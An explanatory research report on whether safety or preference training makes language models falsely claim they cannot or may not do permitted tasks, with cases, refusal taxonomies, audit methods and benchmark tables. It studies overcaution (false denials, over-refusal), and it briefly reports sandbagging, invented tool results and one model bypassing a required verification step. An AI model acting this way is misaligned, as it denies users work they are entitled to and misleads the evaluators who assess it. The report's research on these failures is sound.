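# Does safety training or preference optimisation make language models falsely deny permitted, feasible actions?

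## The question and the training it concerns

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train these models further to answer questions, use software tools and refuse harmful requests. They also want an assistant to admit its limits. For example, a model with no internet connection should say that it cannot look up today's weather. But assistants sometimes claim limits they do not have. This may come from the training that makes models safer or the training that fits them to people's preferences.

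In January 2026, for example, a user asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 for the time, to the minute. The model had a working command line on a Linux computer, as its standing instructions stated. It searched the web, found nothing useful, and replied that it had no real-time clock and that the user should check their own device. After the user objected, the model ran `date`, the standard command for printing the date and time, and it worked. This was one of six similar exchanges the user recorded within ten days.

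The reply about the clock was a *false denial*, meaning a reply that says an action cannot be done or is not allowed when it is both feasible and permitted. An action is *permitted* if the developer's published policy, the instructions of whoever deployed the model, and the user, taken together, allow it. Nobody had forbidden Claude to read a clock. An action is *feasible* if that model can do it with the tools and information it has in that conversation. The model proves this by doing it, as Claude did when it ran `date`.

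The words "in this conversation" matter because whether a denial is false can depend on the available tools and the instructions. In a plain chat window with no command line, the same sentence about having no clock would have been true. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), which tests whether tool-using models detect impossible tasks, also ties feasibility to the available tools, but its instructions bar the models from using their own knowledge in place of a missing tool. Under that rule, a model that stops and reports the missing tool has behaved correctly, even if it could have answered from memory. Without the rule, "I cannot answer that" would be false whenever the model could answer from memory.

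False denials come in two kinds. In a *false inability claim*, the model says "I cannot" or "I have no access", as in the clock case. In a *false prohibition claim*, it says "I am not allowed" and cites a rule that does not apply. This split follows the distinction in *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) between refusals based on what a model is unable to do and refusals based on what it ought not to do. Some replies are hard to classify. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly answered a question about an anemometer, which measures wind speed. When asked again with a weather-lookup tool attached, the model replied that it could only provide weather information. That reply could be a claim about its ability or about the job it had been given, though the earlier correct answer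 shows that the model had the knowledge.

Most of the controlled research measures a related outcome, *over-refusal*, which means declining a request that the applicable policy permits, whatever reason the assistant gives, if any. For example, an assistant over-refuses if someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program and it answers that it would prefer another topic. This is not a false denial, because the assistant has claimed nothing about what is possible or allowed. The two outcomes often overlap, but a training method could make a model decline more often without making it say more false things about itself. A result about over-refusal is therefore at best indirect evidence about false denials.

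### From text predictor to assistant

Developers start building an assistant with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not yet answer users. Given a quiz question, it may well produce another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about the later stages of training, explains that this happens because quiz questions in the training data usually come in a row. Nothing in pretraining specifically teaches the model to describe its own tools correctly, and it may not have any tools at this stage.

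Everything after this is *post-training*, which is when models learn to refuse, according to von Recum and colleagues. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect instructions, pair each with a good reply, and train the model to imitate the replies. If some of the example replies decline, the model learns to decline too, in much the same words. Which requests it learns to decline depends on which requests were paired with those replies.

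In many recipes, the next stage is *preference optimisation*, which trains the model on comparisons between replies. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes its steps. People first compare or rank replies to the same prompt. Developers use those judgments to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which reply people would prefer. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable.

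Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. Developers give the language model pairs of replies, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and adjust it directly towards the preferred one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, gives a reason for choosing a reward model over DPO: a reward model scores replies that the language model has just written, while DPO works from a fixed set of pairs. RLHF can therefore reward or penalise a false denial that the model produces during training. DPO can only act through the replies in its dataset, though its effects may spread to requests similar to those in the dataset.

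Many recipes add a further round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. This round uses no preference judgments. Because of it, the model people use has often had more training since its preference stage.

*Safety tuning* is defined by its purpose, which is to make a model decline harmful requests or handle them safely, whereas preference optimisation is defined by its method. A developer can do safety tuning with supervised fine-tuning alone, or run preference optimisation only on mathematics and poetry. In practice developers mix the two, so a finding that "the preference stage" changed a model's refusals doesn't show whether the method or the safety examples caused the change.

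*Olmo 3* (2025) shows this mixing in the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data. For the Instruct version, meant for everyday chat, the SFT stage used 2,152,112 prompts, including 110,295 (about 5 per cent) from three safety datasets. The DPO stage used 259,922 prompts, including 26,671 (about 10 per cent) from the same three datasets. For many preference pairs, the developers took the preferred reply from a large model and the rejected reply from a much smaller one, rather than having human raters choose, because they assumed that the larger model writes better replies. The preferred replies could therefore include any habit the large model had of disclaiming abilities, although nothing in the recipe shows that this happened.

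The Olmo 3 data also contain a source of "I cannot" that is unrelated to safety. The SFT mix includes 227,579 prompts about using tools, roughly twice the number of safety prompts. About 200,000 of the tool-use examples come from a set in which a language model simulates the tools, and the developers designed that set to include refusals where information or a suitable tool is missing. A model trained on these refusals might learn, as the developers intend, to check which tools it has and decline when the right one is missing. It might also learn to decline requests that look like the refused ones, even when it has the right tool. If false inability claims come from examples like these, they result from a part of post-training other than safety tuning.

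Safety examples in training data are not always labelled as such. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reused the 378,301 preference pairs that Ai2 had assembled for an earlier small model, OLMo 2 1B. No source in that collection has a safety label, but some of the pairs reuse safety prompts from the SFT stage. Safety text can also enter before post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) split the last part of pretraining into branches, one of which included safety data, and then applied identical SFT and DPO to every branch. The branches still differed afterwards. An experimenter who wants a model without safety tuning therefore also has to check the stages before the one called safety tuning.

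Outsiders cannot begin such an inventory for most commercial models because, as von Recum and colleagues point out, the post-training datasets remain largely proprietary. Some refusals also come from outside the trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the *system* that people use, which may add filters that block certain inputs or outputs. If a filter replaces the model's answer with a notice that the assistant cannot help, that denial does not come from the model's training.

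### Three claims in one question

The claim that safety tuning or preference optimisation makes models falsely deny permitted, feasible actions has three parts: that false denials occur, that they are systematic, and that one of these kinds of training causes them. Each part needs its own evidence, but it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

One well-documented case is enough to show that false denials occur, if it establishes that the action was permitted and that the model could do it in that conversation. The clock case establishes both very clearly. It doesn't show how often false denials happen, because six exchanges between one user and one model, nearly all about the time of day, could reflect a widespread pattern or a quirk of one product.

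To count as *systematic*, false denials must also recur under conditions that someone can specify in advance and reproduce. The experiment by Paturi and colleagues comes close to showing this. They put 500 simple questions in ten subject areas to six models, first with no tool available and then with a tool from the same subject area that the question did not require. The models answered 98.2 per cent correctly without a tool and 63.5 per cent with the unneeded one. Adding a short instruction that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer recovered most of the lost correct answers, which suggests that the affected models had treated the tool as a limit on what they were supposed to do.

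That test measured lost answers, and a lost answer is not always a denial. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the useless tool in 76 per cent of trials, so some of its failures probably stem more from the tool call than from any claim of inability. Each question also ran only once per condition, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models under test. But the drop is far too large to be explained by noise, and for some models it is clearly a pattern.

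The experiment cannot show whether training caused this pattern, because the researchers varied the tool and left each model's training unchanged. The differences between models are still suggestive. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none of their answers, while three Gemini models and Llama lost between a third and three quarters of theirs. All six had been post-trained, so post-training does not always produce this failure. If some part of post-training is responsible, researchers still have to find out which.

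The best evidence for the causal claim comes from *matched training runs*, which start from the same model and differ only in the ingredient under test. Comparing the public versions of a model from successive training stages is easier but gives much weaker evidence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) made this comparison for twelve Olmo 3 models, using a set of harmful requests called SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 per cent of the requests. For the Instruct version, the rate fell to 3.0 per cent after SFT and rose again after DPO, and the final model's rate was 3.9 per cent.

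These results don't establish that SFT teaches refusal and DPO partly undoes it, because the prompts also changed between the SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3 Instruct, and the share of safety prompts doubled. The paper warns against drawing causal conclusions about reasoning training from such comparisons, since the models differ in their data and objectives, and the same warning applies to DPO. The results also measure compliance with harmful requests, which is very different from denying an ability such as reading a clock.

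Some comparisons are better controlled. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on safety replies that differed in structure, some with an explicit statement of refusal and some without, then examined how the models treated harmless requests that sound harmful. This design can support a causal conclusion about over-refusal. Extending that conclusion to false denials would require checking what claims the refusals contained.

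Some of the three claims can also be true while others are false. False denials could be common and reproducible but come from tool-use examples, or from ordinary SFT on replies written for assistants that really had no tools. The answer to this report's question would then be no, and a developer who cut back on safety tuning would lose some safety without reducing false denials.

### Why the answer matters

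The most ordinary harm is that users go without help they could have had. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates, found that messages in which ChatGPT declared a limitation halted the task and were associated with students being less likely to return. These messages included policy refusals and many real limitations, such as having no access to an essay the student had not supplied, and the link with return is only a correlation. Still, a student who reads that the assistant cannot run code cannot easily tell whether this is true, so the statement will stop the work even if it is false.

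False denials also make a model's statements about itself less reliable. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues this about models that deny having preferences. It compares them to an employee trained to make false statements about himself. Anyone who discovered this would trust all his later self-reports less. The analogy assumes that the denials come from training, which is still in dispute for models that deny being able to do a task. But some of the harm occurs whatever the cause. If "I cannot" is sometimes false for no visible reason, users have to check it every time, and even honest admissions of a limit lose their value.

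Finally, evaluators may underrate what a model can do. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 99.4 per cent of the questions from Paturi and colleagues when it had no tool and 23.4 per cent when it had an unneeded one. A tester who ran only the second set-up would have concluded that the model did not know a neutron's charge or where Australia's capital is. A test that scored only whether the model left the irrelevant tool alone would have overrated it as close to perfect, since it called the tool in just 7.8 per cent of trials. Underrating a model on school-level questions like these is less serious than underrating its ability to break into a computer network, which could happen if a tester took the reply "I have no way to do that" as the result.

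## "Cannot" and "should not": sorting the kinds of refusal

To count false denials, a researcher first has to decide what each refusal means. "I can't help with that" might mean that the assistant lacks a tool, that a rule forbids the request, or just "no". Researchers have built several schemes for sorting refusals by reason, and the schemes classify this sentence differently. They show what makes false denials hard to detect, although they were not designed to detect them.

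### A taxonomy of reasons

Von Recum and colleagues built a codebook by merging earlier lists of harmful requests with categories they found by reading refusals in public datasets. Of its 16 entries, 14 are kinds of refusal. The other two are for replies that do not refuse and for permitted exceptions, such as translating a question about cannabis.

Six of these are "should not" refusals. Five concern the content of the request: illegal acts, hazardous information, intellectual property, privacy, and sexual or offensive material. The sixth, "chain of command", covers instructions from whoever deployed the model, such as a library telling its assistant not to print whole books.

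The eight "cannot" categories concern the model's limits or the question itself. A model may lack the right *modality*, as when someone asks a text-only model to draw a cat, or the *skill* for a hard calculation. It may lack information because the event happened after its training data ended, because the data never included the fact, because nobody knows the answer, or because the user left something out, such as their location when asking for the nearest restaurant. The last two categories cover questions about preferences, such as the model's favourite colour, and questions with a false premise, such as who the Pope of Maxvorstadt is. (Maxvorstadt is a district of Munich.)

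These categories record the reason given for a refusal, not whether that reason is true. The researchers chose not to judge which refusals are appropriate. In one example of a skill refusal, a user asks for 987,654 times 123,456, and the model replies that it cannot do such large multiplications accurately and recommends a calculator. If the model had a calculator tool, the same reply could be a false claim of inability, but it would get the same label. A dataset can therefore contain many "cannot" refusals but few false denials.

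### What the labelled refusals can show

Von Recum and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 8,650 refusals. They started from a small set of known refusals, searched public datasets for similar ones, and had a language model check the candidates. OpenAI's GPT-4o then proposed labels, and one of eight human annotators checked and corrected each case.

The paper lists 8,422 refusals by source, and 4,894 of them came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. More than half of the sample therefore shows how models replied after training, although developers can reuse such conversations as training data. None of the six listed sources consists of ranked or paired replies, so the sample offers little evidence about the comparisons used in preference optimisation.

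The sample includes both groups of refusal, but not necessarily in the same proportions as training data, because the search favoured refusals resembling those the researchers already had. They write that an unbiased count would need many annotators to label a large random sample, which they judged infeasible. Some developers of public datasets also remove refusals on purpose.

"Chain of command" refusals are especially scarce because most public datasets contain no instructions from a deployer. The researchers dropped that category and analysed the remaining 13. Their analysis therefore omits one kind of false prohibition claim, in which an assistant wrongly cites its deployer's rules.

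To test whether people apply the categories consistently, the researchers had four annotators independently label 501 of the refusals. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers call this moderate and treat 0.67 as sufficient. All four annotators chose the same single category for 27.5 per cent of the refusals, and they used four or more different categories between them for 10.2 per cent.

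Annotators often disagreed about the categories closest to false inability claims. When "modalities" or "skills" was a refusal's majority label, it made up only about half of the labels that refusal received, compared with 78 per cent for sexual and offensive content. This was partly because the researchers deliberately picked unusual refusals, but also because many refusals gave no reason, so annotators had to guess it from the request. The confusions described in the paper are mostly within one group, such as between illegal acts and intellectual property, so people probably agree more on "cannot" versus "should not" than on the 13 categories. The researchers' best automatic classifier matched the human majority only 52 per cent of the time, so any automated judge should be validated.

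The researchers also stopped requiring categories to be mutually exclusive and allowed several labels per refusal. Their example of overlap is a request for a graphic image made to a text-only model, which has to refuse both because the content is disallowed and because it cannot make images. They argue that for almost any set of categories, someone can construct a request that belongs to all of them. In the full sample, 72.4 per cent of refusals still had just one label, but GPT-4o had proposed a single category for each, which may have inflated that figure.

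### Which reasons models state

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by coding only the reason given in a reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, using a scheme based on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. They sort refusals into four groups. A refusal is *capacity-based* if the stated reason is that the model lacks an ability, a tool, information, or something like feelings. It is *policy-based* if the reason is the model's own rules or guidelines, and *ethics-based* if the reason is that the request is harmful, illegal or wrong. A *bare* refusal gives no reason. If a reply gives several reasons, they normally code the one nearest to the words of refusal.

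Two annotators agreed on the stated reason for all 77 refusals in a validation set, which suggests that stated reasons are easier to code than underlying ones. However, both annotators were among the paper's authors, had refined the coding rules over three pilot rounds, and had only four categories to choose from. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which labelled the full set of replies, matched their label in 72 of the 77 cases.

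The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models. Four of the models also ran in a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, so there were 16 set-ups and 3,200 replies. The model itself refused in 2,461 of these replies. The table gives the number of refusals from each model and the percentage that stated each reason. Only the last row includes the reasoning modes.

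| Model | Refusals | Capacity (%) | Policy (%) | Ethics (%) | No reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 157 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5 | 176 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 73.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.3 | 175 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 86.9 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 169 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 88.8 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 159 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 89.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 171 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 91.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 110 | 0 | 20.9 | 74.5 | 4.5 |
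| Grok 4.20 | 141 | 0 | 13.5 | 76.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 183 | 0 | 2.7 | 20.8 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 154 | 1.3 | 12.3 | 18.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 136 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 86.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 126 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 75.4 | 18.3 |
| All 16 set-ups | 2,461 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 70.2 | 23.0 |

Only 19 refusals, or 0.8 per cent, cited capacity. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest share, at 4.1 per cent, and several models never gave this reason. Ethics accounted for 70 per cent of all refusals and for 92 per cent of those from Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited policy most often, in 21 per cent of its refusals. GPT-4o and the two Llama models, which came out earlier than the others, mostly gave no reason. Li and colleagues suggest that cruder safety training may explain these unexplained refusals, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training.

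These figures count against the idea that models routinely present safety refusals as inability. When the models gave a reason for refusing a harmful request, they cited inability about 1 per cent of the time. But the researchers selected only prompts that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, so the results cannot show how often models falsely deny being able to do permitted tasks, such as reading a clock.

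They also did not set out to check whether the stated reasons were true, which would be difficult for the policy-based refusals. In 2024, von Recum and colleagues found that OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, had only six rules and a handful of examples, while the company's full content policy was unpublished. Outsiders will struggle to show that a rule cited by a model does not apply if they cannot look it up.

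### Where false denials begin and end

Declining can be right even when a request is safe. Brahman and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy, CoCoNot, covers such cases. Li and colleagues describe its categories beyond safety as incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and humanising requests. These overlap heavily with the "cannot" group. A request for a restaurant search without a location is incomplete, a request for a drawing from a text-only model is unsupported, a question about the colour of Alexander the Great's eyes is indeterminate, and a question about the model's favourite colour is humanising.

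A reply that correctly reports such a limit is a *justified abstention*. For an unsupported request, the same reply is no longer justified once a developer connects the missing tool.

The multiplication example shows how false denials differ from similar behaviour. Suppose the assistant has a working calculator and nothing forbids arithmetic. If it says it can't multiply numbers this large, it makes a false inability claim. If it says its guidelines rule out arithmetic, it makes a false prohibition claim. If it just suggests another topic, it has over-refused without denying anything. If the user forgot to give the second number, the assistant is right to say it can't answer yet.

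The assistant could also return a wrong product on purpose. This *deliberate underperformance*, often called sandbagging, involves no denial unless the assistant also claims that it could do no better. Von Recum and colleagues leave such replies out of their taxonomy because they count only explicit refusals. The assistant makes the opposite error, claiming too much, if it says that it checked the product on the calculator when it did not.

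In some replies, the model says it cannot do something and also does it. Li and colleagues judge compliance by what a reply delivers because, they note, models often announce a refusal and then carry out the request, or do the reverse. An assistant that says it cannot multiply two numbers and then gives the correct product has still made a false denial, although the user has lost little. Researchers who look for denials only among unhelpful replies would miss it.

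A policy refusal worded as inability is harder to classify. Suppose someone asks an assistant with a working web search for a mayor's private mobile number, and it replies that it has no way to look things up. The statement is false, but the reply falls outside the definition of a false denial because the assistant is not permitted to provide the number. It still misinforms the user, who may give up on finding the mayor's public office number. Studies of safety tuning should record such replies separately, because a model that learns to make this excuse for forbidden requests could start making it for permitted ones.

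### Four hard cases

"I can't help with that" is the most common difficulty in sorting refusals, because "I can't" often means "I won't" in everyday English. Von Recum and colleagues use this sentence or a close variant as an example reply in all six "should not" categories. Their definition of a legal refusal also describes the model as "not being able to" carry out an instruction because that would be illegal. Li and colleagues instead count both "I can't help with that" and "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" as giving no reason.

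This choice greatly affects the results. If every bare refusal in their data counted as a claim of incapacity, the share of such claims would rise from 0.8 to 23.8 per cent, and for GPT-4o from zero to 92 per cent. It is better to count a false inability claim only when the reply names a missing ability, tool or piece of information, and to treat a bare refusal of a permitted request as over-refusal. However, some users will take "can't" literally, so researchers should also report the number of bare refusals.

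When a tool fails, whether the assistant's reply is true depends partly on its wording. If a search returns an error and the assistant says that it can't look up the answer because the search failed, that is true. If it says that it has no search tool, it makes a false statement about itself. That statement still isn't a false denial of a feasible action if the search is down and the assistant has no other way to find the answer. But if the fault was brief and a second attempt would have worked, a flat "I can't" is false. Testers therefore have to retry the tool under the same conditions before they label the reply.

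A model may also succeed at a task only occasionally. If it writes a working program in one attempt out of ten, it is wrong to say "I can't do this", though it could truthfully say "I can't do this reliably". In the multiplication example, the model said only that it could not multiply *accurately*, which may well have been right.

Whether the model can recognise a success also matters. Suppose it writes a working program one time in ten. If it can test its programs and make ten attempts, it has about a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one that works (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming that the attempts are independent. Without testing, it will hand over a faulty program nine times out of ten, and the user may be better off with a refusal. Researchers should fix the required success rate and the number of attempts before testing. Otherwise they could classify the same reply as a false denial or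 an honest one by choosing the threshold afterwards.

A request for a graphic image can be both disallowed and impossible. A text-only model can then honestly give either reason for refusing. If its developer connects an image generator, "I can't create images" becomes untrue, but the request is still disallowed, so the reply is a policy refusal worded as inability. If the deployer instead lifts the ban without adding a generator, "my guidelines don't allow that" becomes untrue, but the model still can't make the image. Either reply is a false denial only when both obstacles are gone. A tester can remove both by connecting an image generator and asking for a picture of a cat. If the generator works and the model still says it can't create images, it has made a false inability claim.

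## How to show that a denied action was permitted and feasible

Asking a model for a picture of a cat can expose one false denial. To measure how often a model makes them, testers must run the same kind of check on many actions, using rules they set before reading any replies. The clock case illustrates the steps.

### Auditing one model

Testers first check whether each action on their list is permitted. They collect the developer's published policy, the deployer's instructions and the user's request, and record whether these together allow the action. Two people should do this separately, before seeing any of the model's replies, because a confident refusal can persuade a reader that some rule must exist.

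Testers who don't check whether an action was permitted may mistake obedience for a false denial. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that use tools stop when they should. In one task, the instructions said not to cancel a trip unless a verification tool confirmed the traveller, and the researchers had made that tool fail. GPT-5 called the tool four times, got an error each time and refused to cancel. Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the traveller's account instead and cancelled the trip. Cancelling was possible but not permitted, so GPT-5 was right to refuse.

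Testers should next list what the model has in the conversation: its tools, the accounts and permissions behind them, and any information the user has supplied. A listed tool may be broken, so testers should call each one with a short script just before the test. Liu and colleagues check whole tasks by using a program to replay the sequence of tool calls each task requires, and they discard any task whose replay fails. A successful replay proves that the tools can complete the task, but not that the model can work out which calls to make.

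Testers should also record the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, because proof that a model can do a task in one harness may not hold in another. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's harness to one called OpenClaw, the share of feasible tasks it completed fell from 76.1 to 69.5 per cent. The company hosting the model also changed, so the harness may not explain the whole drop.

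To prove that a model could have done a task, researchers need to get that same model to do it, because another model's success isn't enough. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a record had the status "disputed" although its other fields showed that the dispute was over. Nine of eleven models read the record correctly and finished, while Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped. The nine successes show that the task was possible, but Kimi may have been unable to interpret the record. The four common ways to get proof from the model itself can each mislead.

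Testers can ask for the same result in different words, such as "run `date` and show me the output". If the model complies, it had the tool and could use it. But the new wording may make the task easier, so it is better to reword the goal than to name the method. In another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the user gave a booking reference, and the model had to look up an internal reservation number before it could verify the traveller. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave the booking reference straight to the verification tool, got the error "Traveler not found" and stopped. Supplying the internal number would have tested only the verification step.

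Testers can use a **forced opening**, in which they write the first words of the reply, such as "I'll check the system clock", and let the model continue. This bypasses a habit of starting with a refusal, although not every commercial service allows it. The model may then invent the result, so testers must compare its answer with the tool log or an independent clock. Gemini 3 Flash invented results even without a forced opening when Liu and colleagues removed a tool that a disaster-relief task required. It called no tools and reported made-up stocks of bottled water and medical kits. A forced opening can also make a model break a rule that does apply, so it cannot show that the action was permitted.

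Testers can check whether a denied action was feasible by restarting the same conversation several times. This gives the model no hints, but a success may be due to chance. Over three runs of the tasks that models should complete, the outcome changed for 9.6 per cent of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 23.2 per cent with Kimi K2.5. Kimi completed 133 of 260 tasks in every run, 61 in only some runs and 66 in none. Whether the 61 count as feasible depends on the success rate that testers chose beforehand. The 66 failures don't prove that Kimi couldn't do those tasks, because a model that denies an ability every time would produce the same result.

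Testers can challenge the denial directly, as the user did in the clock case, and see whether the model then does the task. This keeps the conversation and tools the same. But the objection may give the model a hint or a permission it lacked, or pressure it into making something up. Testers can check for made-up results by raising the same objection when the action is impossible. If the model claims success there, its other claims of success after an objection need independent confirmation.

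After the proofs, testers count denials on fresh attempts, in new conversations with the original wording and the tools reset. They exclude the replies that prompted the audit, because someone picked those for containing denials. The false denial rate is the share of all fresh attempts at permitted, feasible actions that end in a false denial. Testers have to try to prove feasibility for every action on the list, including those the model performs, because checking only the actions it denied would make the rate too high. They should report the actions they couldn't prove feasible as a separate group, since that group may contain the most persistent false denials.

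### Why each feasible request needs an infeasible twin

A model that never admits a limit would make no false denials, but it would invent an answer if asked for the time without access to a clock. Testers can detect this only if they pair each feasible request with an *infeasible twin*, a request that differs as little as possible but that the model cannot fulfil. If the model can use the command line to tell the time, the twin is the same question with the command line and every other source of the time removed.

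Liu and colleagues built 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task where the model should act and one where it should stop. The two tasks differ only in the instruction, the state of the simulated environment or the available tools. A model that always acts or always stops gets no pair fully right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. However, in some of the tasks where the model should stop, the action is possible but risky or ambiguous. The pairs in which the researchers removed a necessary tool are therefore the most useful for studying false denials.

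Twins also stop a model from passing a test by association alone. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Both questions require the same knowledge, and only the state of the room changes the answer. If the model says yes to both, it has probably ignored the state of the room.

A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between the two kinds of error. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a tool. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

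### Discrimination and criterion

Psychologists use signal-detection theory to study decisions under uncertainty. It converts the two error rates into two more informative measures. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard model of how people decide whether they have seen an item before, and the same model works for refusals.

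Suppose that each request gives the model some amount of evidence that the request is infeasible. The evidence varies from request to request along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on d′/2 for infeasible requests and on −d′/2 for feasible ones, so d′ is the distance between the centres. The model refuses whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, c. Let H be the refusal rate on infeasible requests and F the rate on feasible ones, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then:

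H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

The function z reverses Φ, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying it to both equations gives:

z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(F) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives the *discrimination*, d′ = z(H) − z(F). Adding the lines gives −2c, so the *criterion* is c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes infeasible from feasible requests. A lower c means it refuses both kinds of request more readily.

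Three imaginary models show why the distinction matters:

| Model | Infeasible requests refused (H) | Feasible requests refused (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Models B and C both refuse half of the feasible requests. B distinguishes feasible from infeasible requests as well as A does, but its threshold for refusing is too low. Raising that threshold would cut B's false refusals to 16 per cent, though B would also make fewer correct refusals. C cannot distinguish the two kinds of request, so changing its threshold would only raise or lower its refusal rate for both.

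Real models can resemble B. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started from questions that all the leading models it tested had answered correctly, then altered the questions or the accompanying documents. Mild alterations left a question answerable, while stronger ones made it unanswerable. GPT-4o answered only 4.3 per cent of the unanswerable versions but refused more than 60 per cent of the answerable ones, so its d′ is just under 1.5 and its c is about −1. The proof of feasibility is slightly weaker than it looks, because the models had answered the original questions, not the mildly altered versions. However, an expert checked a sample of the alterations and passed 93.1 per cent of them.

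Instructions can change a model's criterion (c) while leaving its discrimination (d′) almost unchanged. When Liu and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 to verify each request and to refuse or ask if any check failed, its rate of stopping on tasks it should have completed rose from 18.8 to 40.7 per cent. Its c fell from 0.01 to −0.65, while its d′ changed little, from 1.73 to 1.77. But the same instruction raised d′ for Gemini 3 Flash, from 1.49 to 1.90, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The stopping rates include requests for clarification as well as refusals, so they overstate how often a model says it cannot act.

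If safety tuning lowers the threshold c, a model will make more denials, both false and correct. Its developer may be able to correct this by shifting the threshold. If training lowers d′, the model has got worse at recognising its own limits. An experimenter who measures only F would see the same rise in both cases.

If a model refuses none or all of the requests in a group, z is infinite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating the refusal rate. The sign of c depends on which response a researcher counts as positive. Dong and colleagues count acting, so a positive c in their work means reluctance to act, the opposite of its meaning here. They also point out that c depends on each benchmark's mix of items, so values of c can be safely compared only on the same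 set of requests.

### A worked example: models that edit images

*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the twin design to models that both interpret and edit images. Its benchmark has 1,050 pairs. In each maze pair, the instruction is the same, but one maze has a path from start to finish and the other has one extra wall that blocks it. A program confirms that only the first can be solved. In the other pairs, the image stays the same and the instruction changes. For example, an infeasible instruction might tell the model to dry out the third pond from the left in a picture with only one pond. Two language models had to agree that no valid edit existed, and three people then reviewed the selected requests and replaced four.

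When the requests didn't mention refusal, the eight models almost never refused. The researchers then added a sentence to every request, feasible or not, telling the model to say so if no solution existed. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the rates with this sentence included.

| Model | Infeasible refused, no reminder (%) | Infeasible refused, reminder (%) | Feasible refused, reminder (%) | d′ | c |
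|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL | 0.4 | 5.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| SenseNova-U1.0 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| UniReason | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Uni-CoT | 0.0 | 40.4 | 25.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| BAGEL | 0.0 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| InternVL-U | 0.2 | 28.1 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| BAGEL-Canvas | 0.0 | 16.0 | 21.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| ThinkMorph | 1.7 | 57.5 | 35.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

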